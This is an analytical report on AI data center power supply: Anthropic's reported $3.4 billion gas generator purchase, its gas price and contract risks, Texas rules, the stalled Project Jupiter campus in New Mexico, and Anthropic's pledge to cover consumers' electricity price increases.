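The Cedar Creek residents learned of the plant in time to contest it. The Texas Tribune found that people in Abilene, where OpenAI's Stargate campus has a 360 MW on-site plant, were surprised when exhaust stacks appeared nearby. It attributed this to minor air permits and to the nondisclosure agreements that many developers require local governments and residents to sign. Secrecy may let a developer build a plant before opposition forms, but it probably makes people less willing to trust the next developer. That matters for Anthropic because it wants to keep expanding in the same part of the state.

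### What Texas requires of large power users

Texas cities can use zoning to refuse these projects, but counties typically can't block development (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). Hill County tried a temporary ban in May and dropped it within weeks after a developer sued. This lack of county power has evidently drawn developers to unincorporated areas, outside any city, which account for almost half of the data centers planned in Texas, compared with 12% of existing ones.

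That leaves most of the decisions to the state. In July Governor Greg Abbott demanded that data center companies "bring their own money, their own power, reuse their own water" and reduce what residents pay for electricity. He also called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods. Anthropic, the data center developer Stack Infrastructure and the power company Nightpeak Energy later agreed to follow his guidelines, which require operators to pay for their electric infrastructure and reuse their water.

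Abbott's demands are hard to meet together. A company that supplies its own power will usually build a gas plant, which needs a pipeline and a lot of land, and most such land is rural. Cedar Creek looks like it would meet his demand for power while offending the neighbors he wants to protect. It's also unclear how a self-powered campus would make electricity cheaper for anyone else. It could sell spare power to the grid, but it would also compete for gas with the plants that supply the grid.

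The guidelines are voluntary, but Senate Bill 6, which Abbott signed in 2025, is law. It covers new users of 75 MW or more seeking to connect to the state's main grid. They must pay at least $100,000 for the connection study, show that they control the site and put up money as security. They must also disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in Texas, because developers often apply in several places and build in one, which makes demand look larger than it is.

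The law matters most to a data center in an emergency. When the grid operator orders blackouts, utilities must be able to cut off power to any large user connected after 2025. The operator can also tell some large users to switch to their backup generators. Anthropic would lose computing capacity for some hours in a rare crisis, unless the backup plant could carry the whole load.

Most of these duties apply only to campuses connected to the grid, which gives developers another reason to generate their own power and never connect. But the Texas blackouts of February 2021 happened partly because wells and pipelines froze and gas plants ran short of fuel. A campus that stays off the grid to avoid being shut down in a winter emergency may lose its gas supply in the same storm.

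### The OnePWR generators

OnePWR Solutions, an equipment supplier in San Antonio, was the seller in the $3.4 billion generator deal that the Financial Times reported. The generators come from Caterpillar and have a total capacity of 1.7 GW. The newspaper called the deal the largest known single purchase of generating equipment by an AI lab.

Anthropic bought gas generators that OnePWR had ordered about two years earlier, after first planning to buy electricity from the company, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic斥资34亿美元采购1.7GW燃气发电设备保障数据中心供电* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times story. OnePWR had ordered before prices rose but needed outside financing to complete the purchase, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $3,4 млрд на газовые генераторы для ЦОД мощностью 1,7 ГВт* (2026). The deal made sense for both companies because Anthropic had plenty of money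 but no place in line for generators.

The generators should arrive over the next two years. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reported that Anthropic avoided a six-year wait.

The evidence for the deal is good but incomplete. Piper Sandler, the investment bank that advised OnePWR, published a notice of a $3.4 billion sale of OnePWR's power generation platform to a "frontier AI lab", which supports the reported price and type of buyer. As Ward pointed out, the notice doesn't name Anthropic or give the capacity, so both details depend on the Financial Times. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to Mercer, and neither company immediately responded to Fortune. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) and the other accounts repeat the newspaper's reporting without independently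 confirming it. The newspaper's identification is probably right, though, because few frontier AI labs have $3.4 billion to spend on generators.

The $3.4 billion price works out to about $2,000 per kilowatt. In 2025, American developers were quoting roughly $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt for complete combined-cycle plants, which capture waste heat to generate more electricity from the same gas. Anthropic would be paying a similar amount for probably simpler machines. The package includes engineering and construction capabilities, but it's unclear how much of the construction cost the price covers. If it covers little, the finished plants will cost considerably more than $2,000 per kilowatt.

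Even so, the price looks reasonable compared with the revenue a delay would forgo. At roughly $1.1 billion of revenue a month per gigawatt, and with a quarter of them kept as spares, the generators would support about $1.4 billion of revenue a month. That revenue would match their price if they brought the capacity online two and a half months sooner, which is far shorter than a six-year wait. The real payback would take longer because the chips cost far more than the generators.

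Over a long life, the generators also cost less than their fuel. If 1.7 GW of generators ran at 80% of capacity for 20 years, the $3.4 billion would come to about $14 per megawatt-hour, before interest and maintenance. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), fuel would cost about $36 per megawatt-hour.

The deal would also bring new operating risks. OnePWR's employees did not move to Anthropic, so Anthropic needs somebody else to install and run what could be several hundred generators. (At 2.5 MW each, a common size for Caterpillar's large gas engines, 1.7 GW would take 680 of them.) It is also unclear where the generators will go. Each needs a site, an air permit and a gas line before it can produce electricity, so Anthropic may have enough generators but still face shortages of these.

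### Twenty years of payments

In Anthropic's 20-year power contracts, by contrast, someone else owns the plant and Anthropic promises to pay. According to Global Data Center Hub, the take-or-pay terms, yearly increases and uncapped fuel charges apply only to certain dedicated power and data center arrangements. Ward noted that Anthropic did not connect the fuel terms to OnePWR.

Each term moves a risk from the plant's owner to Anthropic. If Anthropic contracts for one gigawatt and then needs only 600 MW, under take-or-pay it still pays for the full gigawatt of capacity. Its fuel bill should fall because the plant burns less gas, but fuel is the smaller part of what it pays for a working data center.

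The yearly increases compound. The published accounts of the filing don't include Anthropic's rate, but at 2.5%, for instance, the payment in the twentieth year would be about 60% higher than in the first. That would be harmless if general prices rose as fast, but it would hurt Anthropic if computing kept getting cheaper while the rent on the power plant went up.

An uncapped fuel charge exposes Anthropic to rising gas prices, but a fixed price might cost more. Companies can easily lock in gas prices for a few years, but very few sellers will fix a price for 20. A plant owner who had to absorb every increase would charge heavily for it or fail to get a loan. By taking the fuel risk, Anthropic makes the plant easier to finance and probably gets it sooner. It could also buy some of its gas forward to limit the effect of price increases in the early years.

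Anthropic pays nothing on its $500 million guarantee unless the data center provider fails to pay for its electricity. But the provider is most likely to default when demand for data centers has collapsed, which is also when Anthropic would be least able to pay.

Global Data Center Hub argued that power suppliers have weaker security than chip lessors because power contracts last 20 years and chip leases last five. A chip lessor can take back its chips and lease them to another customer, but a gas plant built for one tenant depends on that tenant's ability to pay for two decades.

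The mismatch may be less worrying than it looks. Chips lose value quickly because better ones replace them, but the better ones still need electricity. As long as power stays scarce, a gigawatt of working generating capacity will be useful in 2040, either to Anthropic or to another company that takes over the space. But a remote plant with no grid connection has only one customer, so if power stopped being scarce, Anthropic could be stuck with an expensive plant while its competitors bought cheap power from the grid.

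### Gas prices and pipeline access

The fuel risk is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a one-gigawatt plant runs at an average of 80% of capacity and burns 9 MMBtu of gas for each megawatt-hour:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ 7.0 million MWh a year

7.0 million MWh × 9 MMBtu ≈ 63 million MMBtu of gas a year

Each $1 rise in the price of gas would therefore cost Anthropic about $63 million a year. The earlier figure of $70 million was based on a more efficient plant running all the time. The 9 MMBtu figure is based on the type of equipment. Better Data Center Project estimated that simple-cycle turbines and engines would make up 80% of the on-site capacity for Anthropic. Developers can install these quickly, but they burn more gas than combined-cycle plants.

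Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or $17.8 billion at an annual rate. A $1 increase in the gas price would add about 0.4% to that for one gigawatt, and about $158 million, or 0.9%, for all 2.5 GW of on-site gas. If gas rose by $6, roughly the difference between a normal price of $3 and the 2022 peak, the extra cost on 2.5 GW would be about $950 million, or a bit over 5%. Shareholders would notice that, but Anthropic spent more than five times as much on short-term compute in a single quarter. The percentages should also shrink, because Anthropic's total compute bill will be much larger by the time these plants are running.

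Even an extreme gas price would cost less than a month without power.

| Event at a one-gigawatt site | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- |
| Gas costs $1 more for a year | $63 million in fuel |
| Gas costs $6 more for a year | $380 million in fuel |
| Gas costs $200 per MMBtu for five days | $173 million in fuel |
| The site has no power for a month | $1.1 billion in revenue |
| The pipeline arrives six months late | $6.8 billion in revenue |

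During the February 2021 storm, spot prices at some Texas trading points rose above $200. At that price, a one-gigawatt plant would have burned about $35 million of gas a day, slightly less than the roughly $37 million in daily revenue it might support. Anthropic would probably have kept the plant running and paid the bill, as an uncapped pass-through would have required. A plant with a longer, fixed-price gas contract would have paid much less.

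The two risks are connected because prices go that high mainly when gas can't reach the people who need it. Firm pipeline capacity protects against some of this, but it doesn't help if the wells freeze. Stored diesel or a second pipeline would help more, though each would add cost and probably require more permits.

Pipeline risk varies a lot by state. In Appalachia, the region that Marcellus Drilling News covers, opponents have delayed or stopped several interstate pipelines. Building is easier in Texas, where a pipeline that stays within the state doesn't need federal approval as an interstate line and companies build quickly. West Texas has had so much gas and so few pipelines that producers have at times paid buyers to take it. The uncertainty for a campus near Waco is whether a pipeline will have space to bring that gas several hundred miles east.

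Anthropic told investors to expect "increased competition among users for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity", Hong reported, because only some states allow on-site plants and data center operators will crowd into those states. Texas is an obvious candidate for this crowding. *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026) described a handful of Texas projects whose combined emissions would match those of a mid-sized industrialized country.

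If developers built all 177 GW of on-site gas generation planned nationally and ran it like the plant in the example, it would burn roughly 30 billion cubic feet of gas a day, more than a quarter of current US production. They won't build all of it, but even a third would use enough gas to raise the price for everyone, including the utilities that burn it to serve households, and would fill a lot of pipelines. Anthropic can afford the higher price fairly comfortably, but a campus that seeks pipeline space after its neighbors have taken it may have to wait for a new line, just as it would have waited for a grid connection.

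## Local opposition and the stalled New Mexico campus

Project Jupiter, a data-center campus under construction at Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico, is the best-documented case of local opposition holding up an AI company's power supply. Oracle plans to rent the campus and use it to supply OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Anthropic is not a party to the project, but elsewhere it also depends on rented buildings, a private power plant and gas delivered by pipeline.

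### Project Jupiter

The campus is planned to cover around 3 million square feet, according to ConstructConnect. Its developers include BorderPlex Digital Assets, Yucca Growth Infrastructure and Stack Infrastructure. The investment firm Blue Owl owns Stack, which also accepted Governor Abbott's guidelines in Texas.

The developers won their first approval fairly easily in September 2025, when the Doña Ana County commission authorized up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds. Under these bonds, the county nominally owns the property, and the developer makes agreed payments instead of paying most property tax. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center has since filed two lawsuits on behalf of local activists. It argues that officials approved the campus before key assessments of its effects on the environment, water and the community, according to Osipov, citing Business Insider.

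Securing power has been much harder. The original design used gas turbines and diesel generators, which needed state air permits. The state received more than 7,000 comments, and in March 2026 it agreed to a public hearing and postponed its decision from April to July (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). Meanwhile, the State Land Office, which manages state-owned land, denied five applications connected with the project, including rights-of-way for a gas pipeline.

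On April 27 Oracle dropped the turbines in favor of up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy (Oracle, 2026). Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they produce much less smog-forming pollution, but they still emit carbon dioxide. The campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions are 10.1 million tons a year, twice Albuquerque's, according to D'Ammassa (2026). The Environmental Law Center had the same concerns about the fuel cells as about the turbines.

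The fuel cells also need the pipeline. In July the Land Office refused it again, this time rejecting a 17-mile extension proposed by the pipeline company Energy Transfer. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* that officials cited water consumption, carbon dioxide and the limited revenue for the state. By August the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*.

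New Energy Economy, a clean-energy group in Santa Fe, then challenged the air permit, telling the New Mexico Supreme Court that a hearing on the plant was premature while its fuel pipeline lacked approval. In August the court paused the hearing, which was due to begin on September 14. It also halted an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization, on hold*). On September 1 the court refused the developers' request for a partial restart, News From The States reported.

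Water disputes in the area predate the campus. A settlement in May among New Mexico, Texas, Colorado and the federal government requires New Mexico to pump less groundwater along the lower Rio Grande. Gentin reported concerns that the project's water use could make it harder for the state to meet its obligations to its neighbors. Oracle says the fuel cells greatly reduce the water the campus needs.

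On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay on the air permit and rejected the challenges from both environmental groups (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The state's next hearing date was December 7 (Bowling, 2026, *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December*), so the failed challenge still came with a twelve-week delay.

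Then in early November, the state and the developers asked to postpone the hearing. According to Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, this was the first delay the developers had sought, and the buildings they had already put up still had no power. In October, they were still waiting for the permit to start building the power plant. Oracle maintained in September that the project was on schedule for 2028. That is still possible because fuel cells come in small units that crews can install quickly, but the schedule now has much less room for delay.

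### What Oracle's notice does

On September 24, a week after the court lifted the stay, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the Blue Owl unit developing the campus a force majeure notice citing potential delays in securing power. The fullest account of the notice's effect is a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), which relies on an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

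According to that person, Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances, including through the notice, and it pays the cost of the project's debt. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development, rising to around 11% when the campus is complete. If the campus opens late, the notice extends the period in which Oracle pays the lower rent. Blue Owl then collects the higher rent for the full term, starting later.

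On those figures, the saving is only $60 million a year (two percentage points on $3 billion), or $5 million for each month of delay. News From The States reported that a lawyer for Yucca put the developer's own losses at $325 million a month from November. That would be more than a tenth of Blue Owl's equity every month, so it presumably includes debt costs, idle contractors or lost rent. The lawyer was also arguing for an early hearing, which gave her a reason to choose a high number.

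Oracle's force majeure claim might not survive a dispute. The contract made Oracle responsible for securing the power, and courts tend to read force majeure clauses narrowly. A landlord could argue that permit trouble was a foreseeable part of that work. Blue Owl hasn't publicly disputed the claim, and said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project.

The notice does not help OpenAI, which is waiting for the computers, because it only adjusts the rent between Oracle and the landlord and brings no electricity to the site. If Oracle's contract with OpenAI has a similar clause, Oracle might also be excused for delivering late, which would leave OpenAI with no claim for damages. OpenAI would probably not have to pay for compute it never received, but it would still have to find it elsewhere.

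Anthropic could end up in OpenAI's position under its cloud contracts, dependent on a provider that depends on a landlord, or closer to Oracle's position under its leases. The crucial term is who has to secure the power. With Anthropic Direct, the partner does, which is a better arrangement than Oracle has. But Anthropic could take on some of that responsibility if it brings its own generators to a site, as the reported $3.4 billion purchase suggests it may.

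At the earlier rough figure of $1.1 billion in monthly revenue per gigawatt, a 2 GW campus that opened a month late would cost Anthropic about $2.2 billion in revenue. A rent saving like Oracle's would cover about 0.2% of that.

The New Mexico delay might affect Anthropic indirectly. If OpenAI had to replace the missing capacity quickly, it would bid in the same expensive short-term market where Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter.

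### Where opponents can intervene

A data center needs approval from several bodies that don't coordinate with each other. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centers, listed many of the early fights in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The table combines some of the report's examples with those from New Mexico.

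| Decision | Who usually makes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning | City or county | Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its zoning ordinance and ended a $1.5 billion project |
| Air permit | State environmental regulator | Project Jupiter's hearing slipped from September to December |
| Water | State water officials or local utility | New Mexico's Supreme Court halted use of a construction well |
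| Power lines and substations | Utility and state commission | Opponents of a Virginia project turned to the substation it needs |
| Tax incentives | County or state | King George County, Virginia, voted to renegotiate a deal with Amazon |
| Lawsuits | Courts | Activists filed at least three suits over a $24.7 billion project in Virginia |

Opponents of a project usually have the best chance of stopping it at the zoning stage. A county board deciding whether to rezone farmland for industrial use has wide discretion, and its members live near the residents who object. An air regulator has less discretion, because an applicant that meets the legal standards is generally entitled to a permit. Opponents of an air permit are therefore more likely to win a delay or stricter conditions than a refusal.

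Removing a tax break doesn't prohibit construction, but it can make another county more attractive to developers. Opponents of the New Mexico campus have also targeted incentives. Their presentation to state legislators, *Project Jupiter*, proposed barring water- and carbon-intensive projects from industrial revenue bonds and requiring full impact studies before any incentive is granted.

Generating power on site avoids much of the utility stage but gives opponents a plant and a pipeline to contest. Data Center Watch predicted in 2025 that projects with their own power supplies would probably attract more opposition. In New Mexico, the pipeline was at least as vulnerable as a transmission line might have been.

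Opponents can also vote out officials who support a project. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member on the ballot who had supported a proposed Amazon data center. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials over a $100 million project, and the new board canceled it.

Developers also have lawyers, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reported that developers were fighting back and had begun to win.

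### How many projects opponents have stopped

Raimonde reported that Data Center Watch counted at least 106 US projects, worth about $198 billion, that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. The count includes delayed projects, so not all 106 were cancelled.

Data Center Watch's first report called a project "blocked" if local authorities denied it a permit or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition. It called a project "delayed" if its timetable had slipped, for reasons such as a longer review, a temporary denial, a lawsuit or a redesign, while the developer continued to seek approval. The definition sets no minimum delay, so a project that loses a few months can count at its full value, the same as one that is never built. If the 2026 counts use these definitions, the $198 billion is the full value of the affected projects, which is much larger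 than the value lost.

Of the $64 billion in the first total, $46 billion was delayed and $18 billion was blocked. One Arizona project by the developer Tract accounted for $14 billion of the blocked amount. Three months after withdrawing it, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support.

Data Center Watch gathers its cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It warned that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since infrastructure, utility capacity and the market also matter. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy that sells services to data center developers, added that analysts had compiled the first report partly with AI tools. It also said that 10a Labs, which works for AI and technology companies, funds the project. Exponent wrote that local groups had not opposed several of the large "blocked"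 projects, but this seems to be a misreading, because the report describes local opposition to each of the six it lists.

The 2026 figures also contain a discrepancy. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second. The dollar figures add up to the half-year total of $198 billion, but the project counts add up to 120, not 106. Fourteen projects may have run into trouble in both quarters, but then the half-year total should have included their dollar value only once, and it apparently didn't.

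New Mexico postponed its air permit decision for Project Jupiter in March, so the campus seems to meet Data Center Watch's definition of a delayed project. But its advertised price of $165 billion is more than Data Center Watch's total for all 75 projects that quarter. Data Center Watch either left Jupiter out or valued it at far less. Announced prices for these campuses vary so much that the number of projects is probably more useful than their total dollar value.

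Other trackers have found less disruption than Data Center Watch. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) estimated that opposition had stalled, blocked or led to the withdrawal of $137 billion to $172 billion of projects between January 2024 and May 2026. Data Center Watch's totals for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 alone come to about $286 billion. In February the research firm Sightline was tracking only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while nearly 6 GW of new capacity had come online in 2025.

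These figures are compatible if opponents delay many projects but stop few. There are signs that they are now stopping more. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the planned investment halted in the third quarter of 2026 at $64 billion. In the second quarter, disrupted projects amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period, though many of the disrupted projects may eventually open.

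### What the polls can't tell investors

Most Americans don't want a data center near them. A September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst found 65% of voters opposed to local AI data centers and 11% in favor. Gallup found 70% opposed, and TechRadar reported 59% in a headline. Results depend on when pollsters ask, whom they ask and whether the question mentions jobs or electricity bills, so the gap between 59% and 70% doesn't establish a trend.

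The polls are a poor guide to what happens to any particular project. They measure how many people object, but a rezoning can depend on five commissioners and the forty residents who attend the hearing. Someone who tells a pollster they are opposed may never attend a hearing, sue anyone or change their vote. An air regulator isn't supposed to base its decisions on how many people object.

Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in June, partly because few Americans of any opinion do. Most opponents therefore have no local project to vote on, but they can influence state legislators and governors, and a state law can affect many sites at once.

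The number of organized groups may be a better indicator of local opposition than polls, since a group can hire a lawyer. Data Center Watch's count of active groups more than doubled from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 after the first quarter of 2026, then rose only slightly to 843 after the second. The existing groups may still be growing or becoming more effective.

### Moratoriums and the 2026 elections

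Unlike a permit fight, a moratorium stops good and bad projects alike. Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch, and the proposals came from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, and Oklahoma's attempt also failed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause, which still needed the governor's signature.

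Local bans are easier to pass but apply to a smaller area. A developer can often move to the next county or, as in Hill County, Texas, get the ban dropped by suing.

Governors can also act without a legislature, as Josh Shapiro did with his order on data centers in Pennsylvania. An executive order can change how state agencies handle permits, but it can't by itself change a township's zoning, and the next governor can revoke it.

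According to one unconfirmed report, the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia called for moratoriums after the November 2026 elections. That report alone isn't enough reason for investors to treat the three states as closed to new data centers. The nearest documented position in Texas is Abbott's call in July for a ban in rural neighborhoods, which is much narrower than a statewide moratorium. A governor would normally need the legislature to pass a statewide one. Texas matters most of the three to Anthropic because the company has leased or is considering campuses there.

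The November elections could matter more directly in New Mexico. Term limits prevented both the governor and the land commissioner from running again, so their successors take office in January 2027. The governor appoints the environment secretary, whose department decides on the air permit, and the commissioner runs the office that twice refused the pipeline. If the hearing moves past December, new officials may well make both decisions holding up the campus.

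### The case for building

Oracle (2026) urged the state to approve the air permit, estimating that Project Jupiter would add $384 million a year to the county's economy during construction and $113 million a year once it opened. It also promised $360 million in payments to the county for schools, infrastructure and local services, and $50 million to improve local water systems.

These are Oracle's own estimates, and economic output isn't the same as wages or tax revenue. The estimated benefit also falls by about 70% when construction ends. Still, $360 million over 30 years, or $12 million a year, is a lot for a county of around 230,000 people. A resident who wants better schools could reasonably support the campus, while the state land commissioner could reasonably object that the state itself would get little, which was one of the reasons for refusing the pipeline.

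Construction unions have a more immediate interest because their members need the jobs now. A long dispute hurts those workers even if the developer eventually wins. Yucca's lawyer warned that delay would make the project "start to abandon employment opportunities in New Mexico".

Oracle has also tried to answer the complaint about electricity. Its plant will have no connection to the public grid, and Oracle (2026) said it would pay for the entire plant. It expects to have surplus power and would like to sell it to the region, "subject to technical, regulatory, and commercial requirements". Local customers would benefit only if somebody connected the plant to the grid, and Oracle's offer does not yet have a date.

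Supporters also argue that the United States must build computing capacity quickly to stay ahead in AI, and that a few hundred objectors shouldn't be able to delay infrastructure the whole country will use. The argument has some merit because the benefits of a large campus spread across millions of users while the noise, exhaust and water use stay in one county, so local officials will tend to refuse projects that are worthwhile overall. But that imbalance is also a reason to pay the county more, and the country could need more computing capacity without needing this campus on this site.

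Congress may try to speed up permitting. Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) used Project Jupiter to examine a federal bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill could have difficulty speeding up this project because New Mexico refused the pipeline as a landowner and a state office is handling the air permit. Data Center Watch similarly said that the White House has limited control over delays because local authorities make most of the decisions.

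### Spreading compute across suppliers

Anthropic is fairly well protected against a single stalled campus like Project Jupiter. Its capacity is spread across several cloud suppliers and landlords, so if a county refuses one campus, the other sites keep working.

Spreading capacity across several sites can make a large delay less likely. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic needs 4.5 GW of new capacity in 2027. Suppose each new site has a 20% chance of opening late. If all 4.5 GW were at one site, there would be a 20% chance that none of it would be ready on time. With nine 500 MW sites and independent delays, the chance that more than half the capacity would be late falls to about 2%.

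But the average amount of late capacity is 0.9 GW in both cases. Spreading the sites out makes a disaster unlikely but a moderate delay very likely, because the chance that all nine open on time is only 13%. Anthropic has been short of compute all along, so even a moderate delay would hurt it. At $1.1 billion a month per gigawatt, 0.9 GW is worth about $1 billion of revenue a month.

The example also assumes that delays at different sites are independent, which is optimistic. A statewide moratorium would affect every unfinished site in the state. Activists copy tactics that worked elsewhere, and Anthropic's suppliers are all competing for the same turbines, transformers and pipeline space. Several of Anthropic's reported campuses are in central Texas, and the 1.6 GW plant planned near Waco would alone serve about a third of the capacity the company needs to add in 2027.

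The cloud companies offer a different kind of protection because they can move a customer to another of their data centers, but Anthropic warned that they might serve themselves first. If opposition delayed enough projects to create a general shortage, having three cloud providers would help less, because all three would be short of capacity at the same time.

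## The pledge to cover consumers' electricity price increases

Many people who oppose data centers worry about their electricity bills. On February 11, 2026, eight months before it published its S-1, Anthropic promised to cover any electricity price increases that its data centers cause for American consumers. The average household bill rose nearly 10% in 2025, according to federal figures cited by KOAA, a Colorado television station.

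### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's firmest commitment is to pay for 100% of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that a utility would otherwise pass on to other customers. It will pay through higher monthly electricity charges instead of a lump sum.

Anthropic also said it would "work to" bring new power generation online to match its data centers' needs. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* (2026), this means adding generation rather than buying credits or contracting for existing capacity. Until that generation is running, Anthropic will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised prices, and will cover that amount.

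To reduce strain on the grid, Anthropic is investing in systems that cut its data centers' power use when demand peaks, and in tools that help the grid run more efficiently. It didn't commit to a number of megawatts or hours. (A final item, on local communities, covers jobs, water-efficient cooling and work with local leaders.)

Anthropic pledged to cover increases in other consumers' electricity prices. This pledge is separate from the fuel costs it bears at its gas plants, as Ward pointed out. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) described the promise as covering the full cost of the electricity that Anthropic's data centers use, but any customer who pays its bill already does roughly that.

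### Which data centers the pledge covers

These commitments apply directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own workloads. These should include the Anthropic Direct sites and probably the campuses that landlords are building for it in Texas and Kentucky. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices, so the pledge doesn't cover ordinary cloud capacity.

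The pledge leaves out most of the computing Anthropic has used so far, but it should cover a growing share as the company moves into dedicated data centers.

Some sites are hard to classify. If Amazon builds a new data center and uses it mostly for Anthropic's work, the building isn't an existing data center, but Anthropic may not consider itself one of the developers. The neighbors would then depend on whatever Amazon had promised.

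### Shared network costs

A utility that builds a substation recovers the cost over decades. Each year it charges customers part of the original cost, plus interest, taxes and a profit for shareholders. Regulators usually spread much of this charge across many customers because everyone uses the grid.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a utility spends $300 million on a line and a substation for one data center, and its annual charge is 10% of the cost:

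$300 million × 10% = $30 million a year

$30 million ÷ 1 million households = $30 a year for each household

If a million households share the $30 million cost, each pays $2.50 a month for equipment it didn't need. Under the pledge, Anthropic would pay the full amount instead.

Data centers have not usually paid the full cost of infrastructure built for them. Cornell researchers Cheng Feng and Fengqi You estimated that data centers paid $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, and that residents paid most of the rest. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a blog post based on the university's announcement and press coverage. Lower-income, rural households paid a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026).

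Anthropic can afford its part. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the construction of 371 announced data center projects in Texas by 2030, with a total demand of 38.9 GW. It estimates that the transmission network would need about $32.4 billion of reinforcement, or roughly $830 million per gigawatt. At the same 10% annual charge, one gigawatt would cost Anthropic $83 million a year, which is two or three days of revenue at the earlier rough figure of $1.1 billion a month.

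The harder problem is deciding which upgrades the pledge covers. Anthropic promised to pay for upgrades "needed to interconnect" its data centers, which clearly includes a substation beside a campus. But a utility might also strengthen a line a hundred miles away that carries power to the campus, two competing data centers and a growing suburb. The utility could reasonably read the pledge to cover all of the cost of that work, a quarter of it or none.

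Monthly payments could also stop before they cover the full cost. If Anthropic left the $300 million site after five years, it would have paid $150 million, some of it for interest and profit rather than repayment. Other customers could have to pay the rest unless Anthropic's contract required it to keep paying.

### Higher market prices

New demand can also raise the price of electricity itself. In a typical wholesale market, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers from power plants first and pays every plant it uses the price of the most expensive offer it accepts. When a data center adds demand, the operator may have to use a more expensive plant, which raises the price of all power in that market, including power from plants whose costs haven't changed.

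Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationwide by 2025 and by 15% in Northern Virginia, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). In their preferred case, the national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money paid to generators goes to plants that would have run anyway.

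Some regions also have a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, buys this capacity in auctions. For the year that began in June 2025, the price in most of the region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. Zhou and colleagues call growth in data center demand the dominant driver of that increase.

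For a second hypothetical, suppose the capacity price rises by $50 per MW-day in a market with 10 GW of demand:

$50 × 10,000 MW × 365 days ≈ $183 million a year

Everyone who uses power in that market, including the data centers, shares the $183 million cost. In a 150 GW market, roughly the size of PJM, the same increase would cost about $2.7 billion.

### Why it is hard to assign a price increase to one company

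A utility can invoice for a substation, but working out how much of a capacity auction's single price Anthropic caused requires estimating what the price would have been without Anthropic.

The answer depends heavily on the method. Suppose five companies each add 1 GW to the 10 GW market. The grid has spare plants for the first four gigawatts, so each raises the price by $5. The fifth requires an expensive new plant and raises the price by $30, which brings the total to the same $50 as before.

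| How to calculate Anthropic's share | Price effect per MW-day | Annual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat Anthropic as the first to arrive | $5 | $18 million |
| Divide the increase equally | $10 | $37 million |
| Compare the market with and without Anthropic | $30 | $110 million |

All three methods are defensible. The comparison with and without Anthropic gives the same $110 million for each of the five companies, because removing any one of them would make the expensive plant unnecessary. If all five paid that amount, consumers would get back three times what they had lost.

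The Texas model shows similar jumps. With a quarter of the announced data centers, wholesale prices added 0.67 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs. Going from a quarter to three quarters added another 0.09 cents, and the final quarter added 0.36 cents. A company's bill would depend heavily on where the experts placed it in that sequence.

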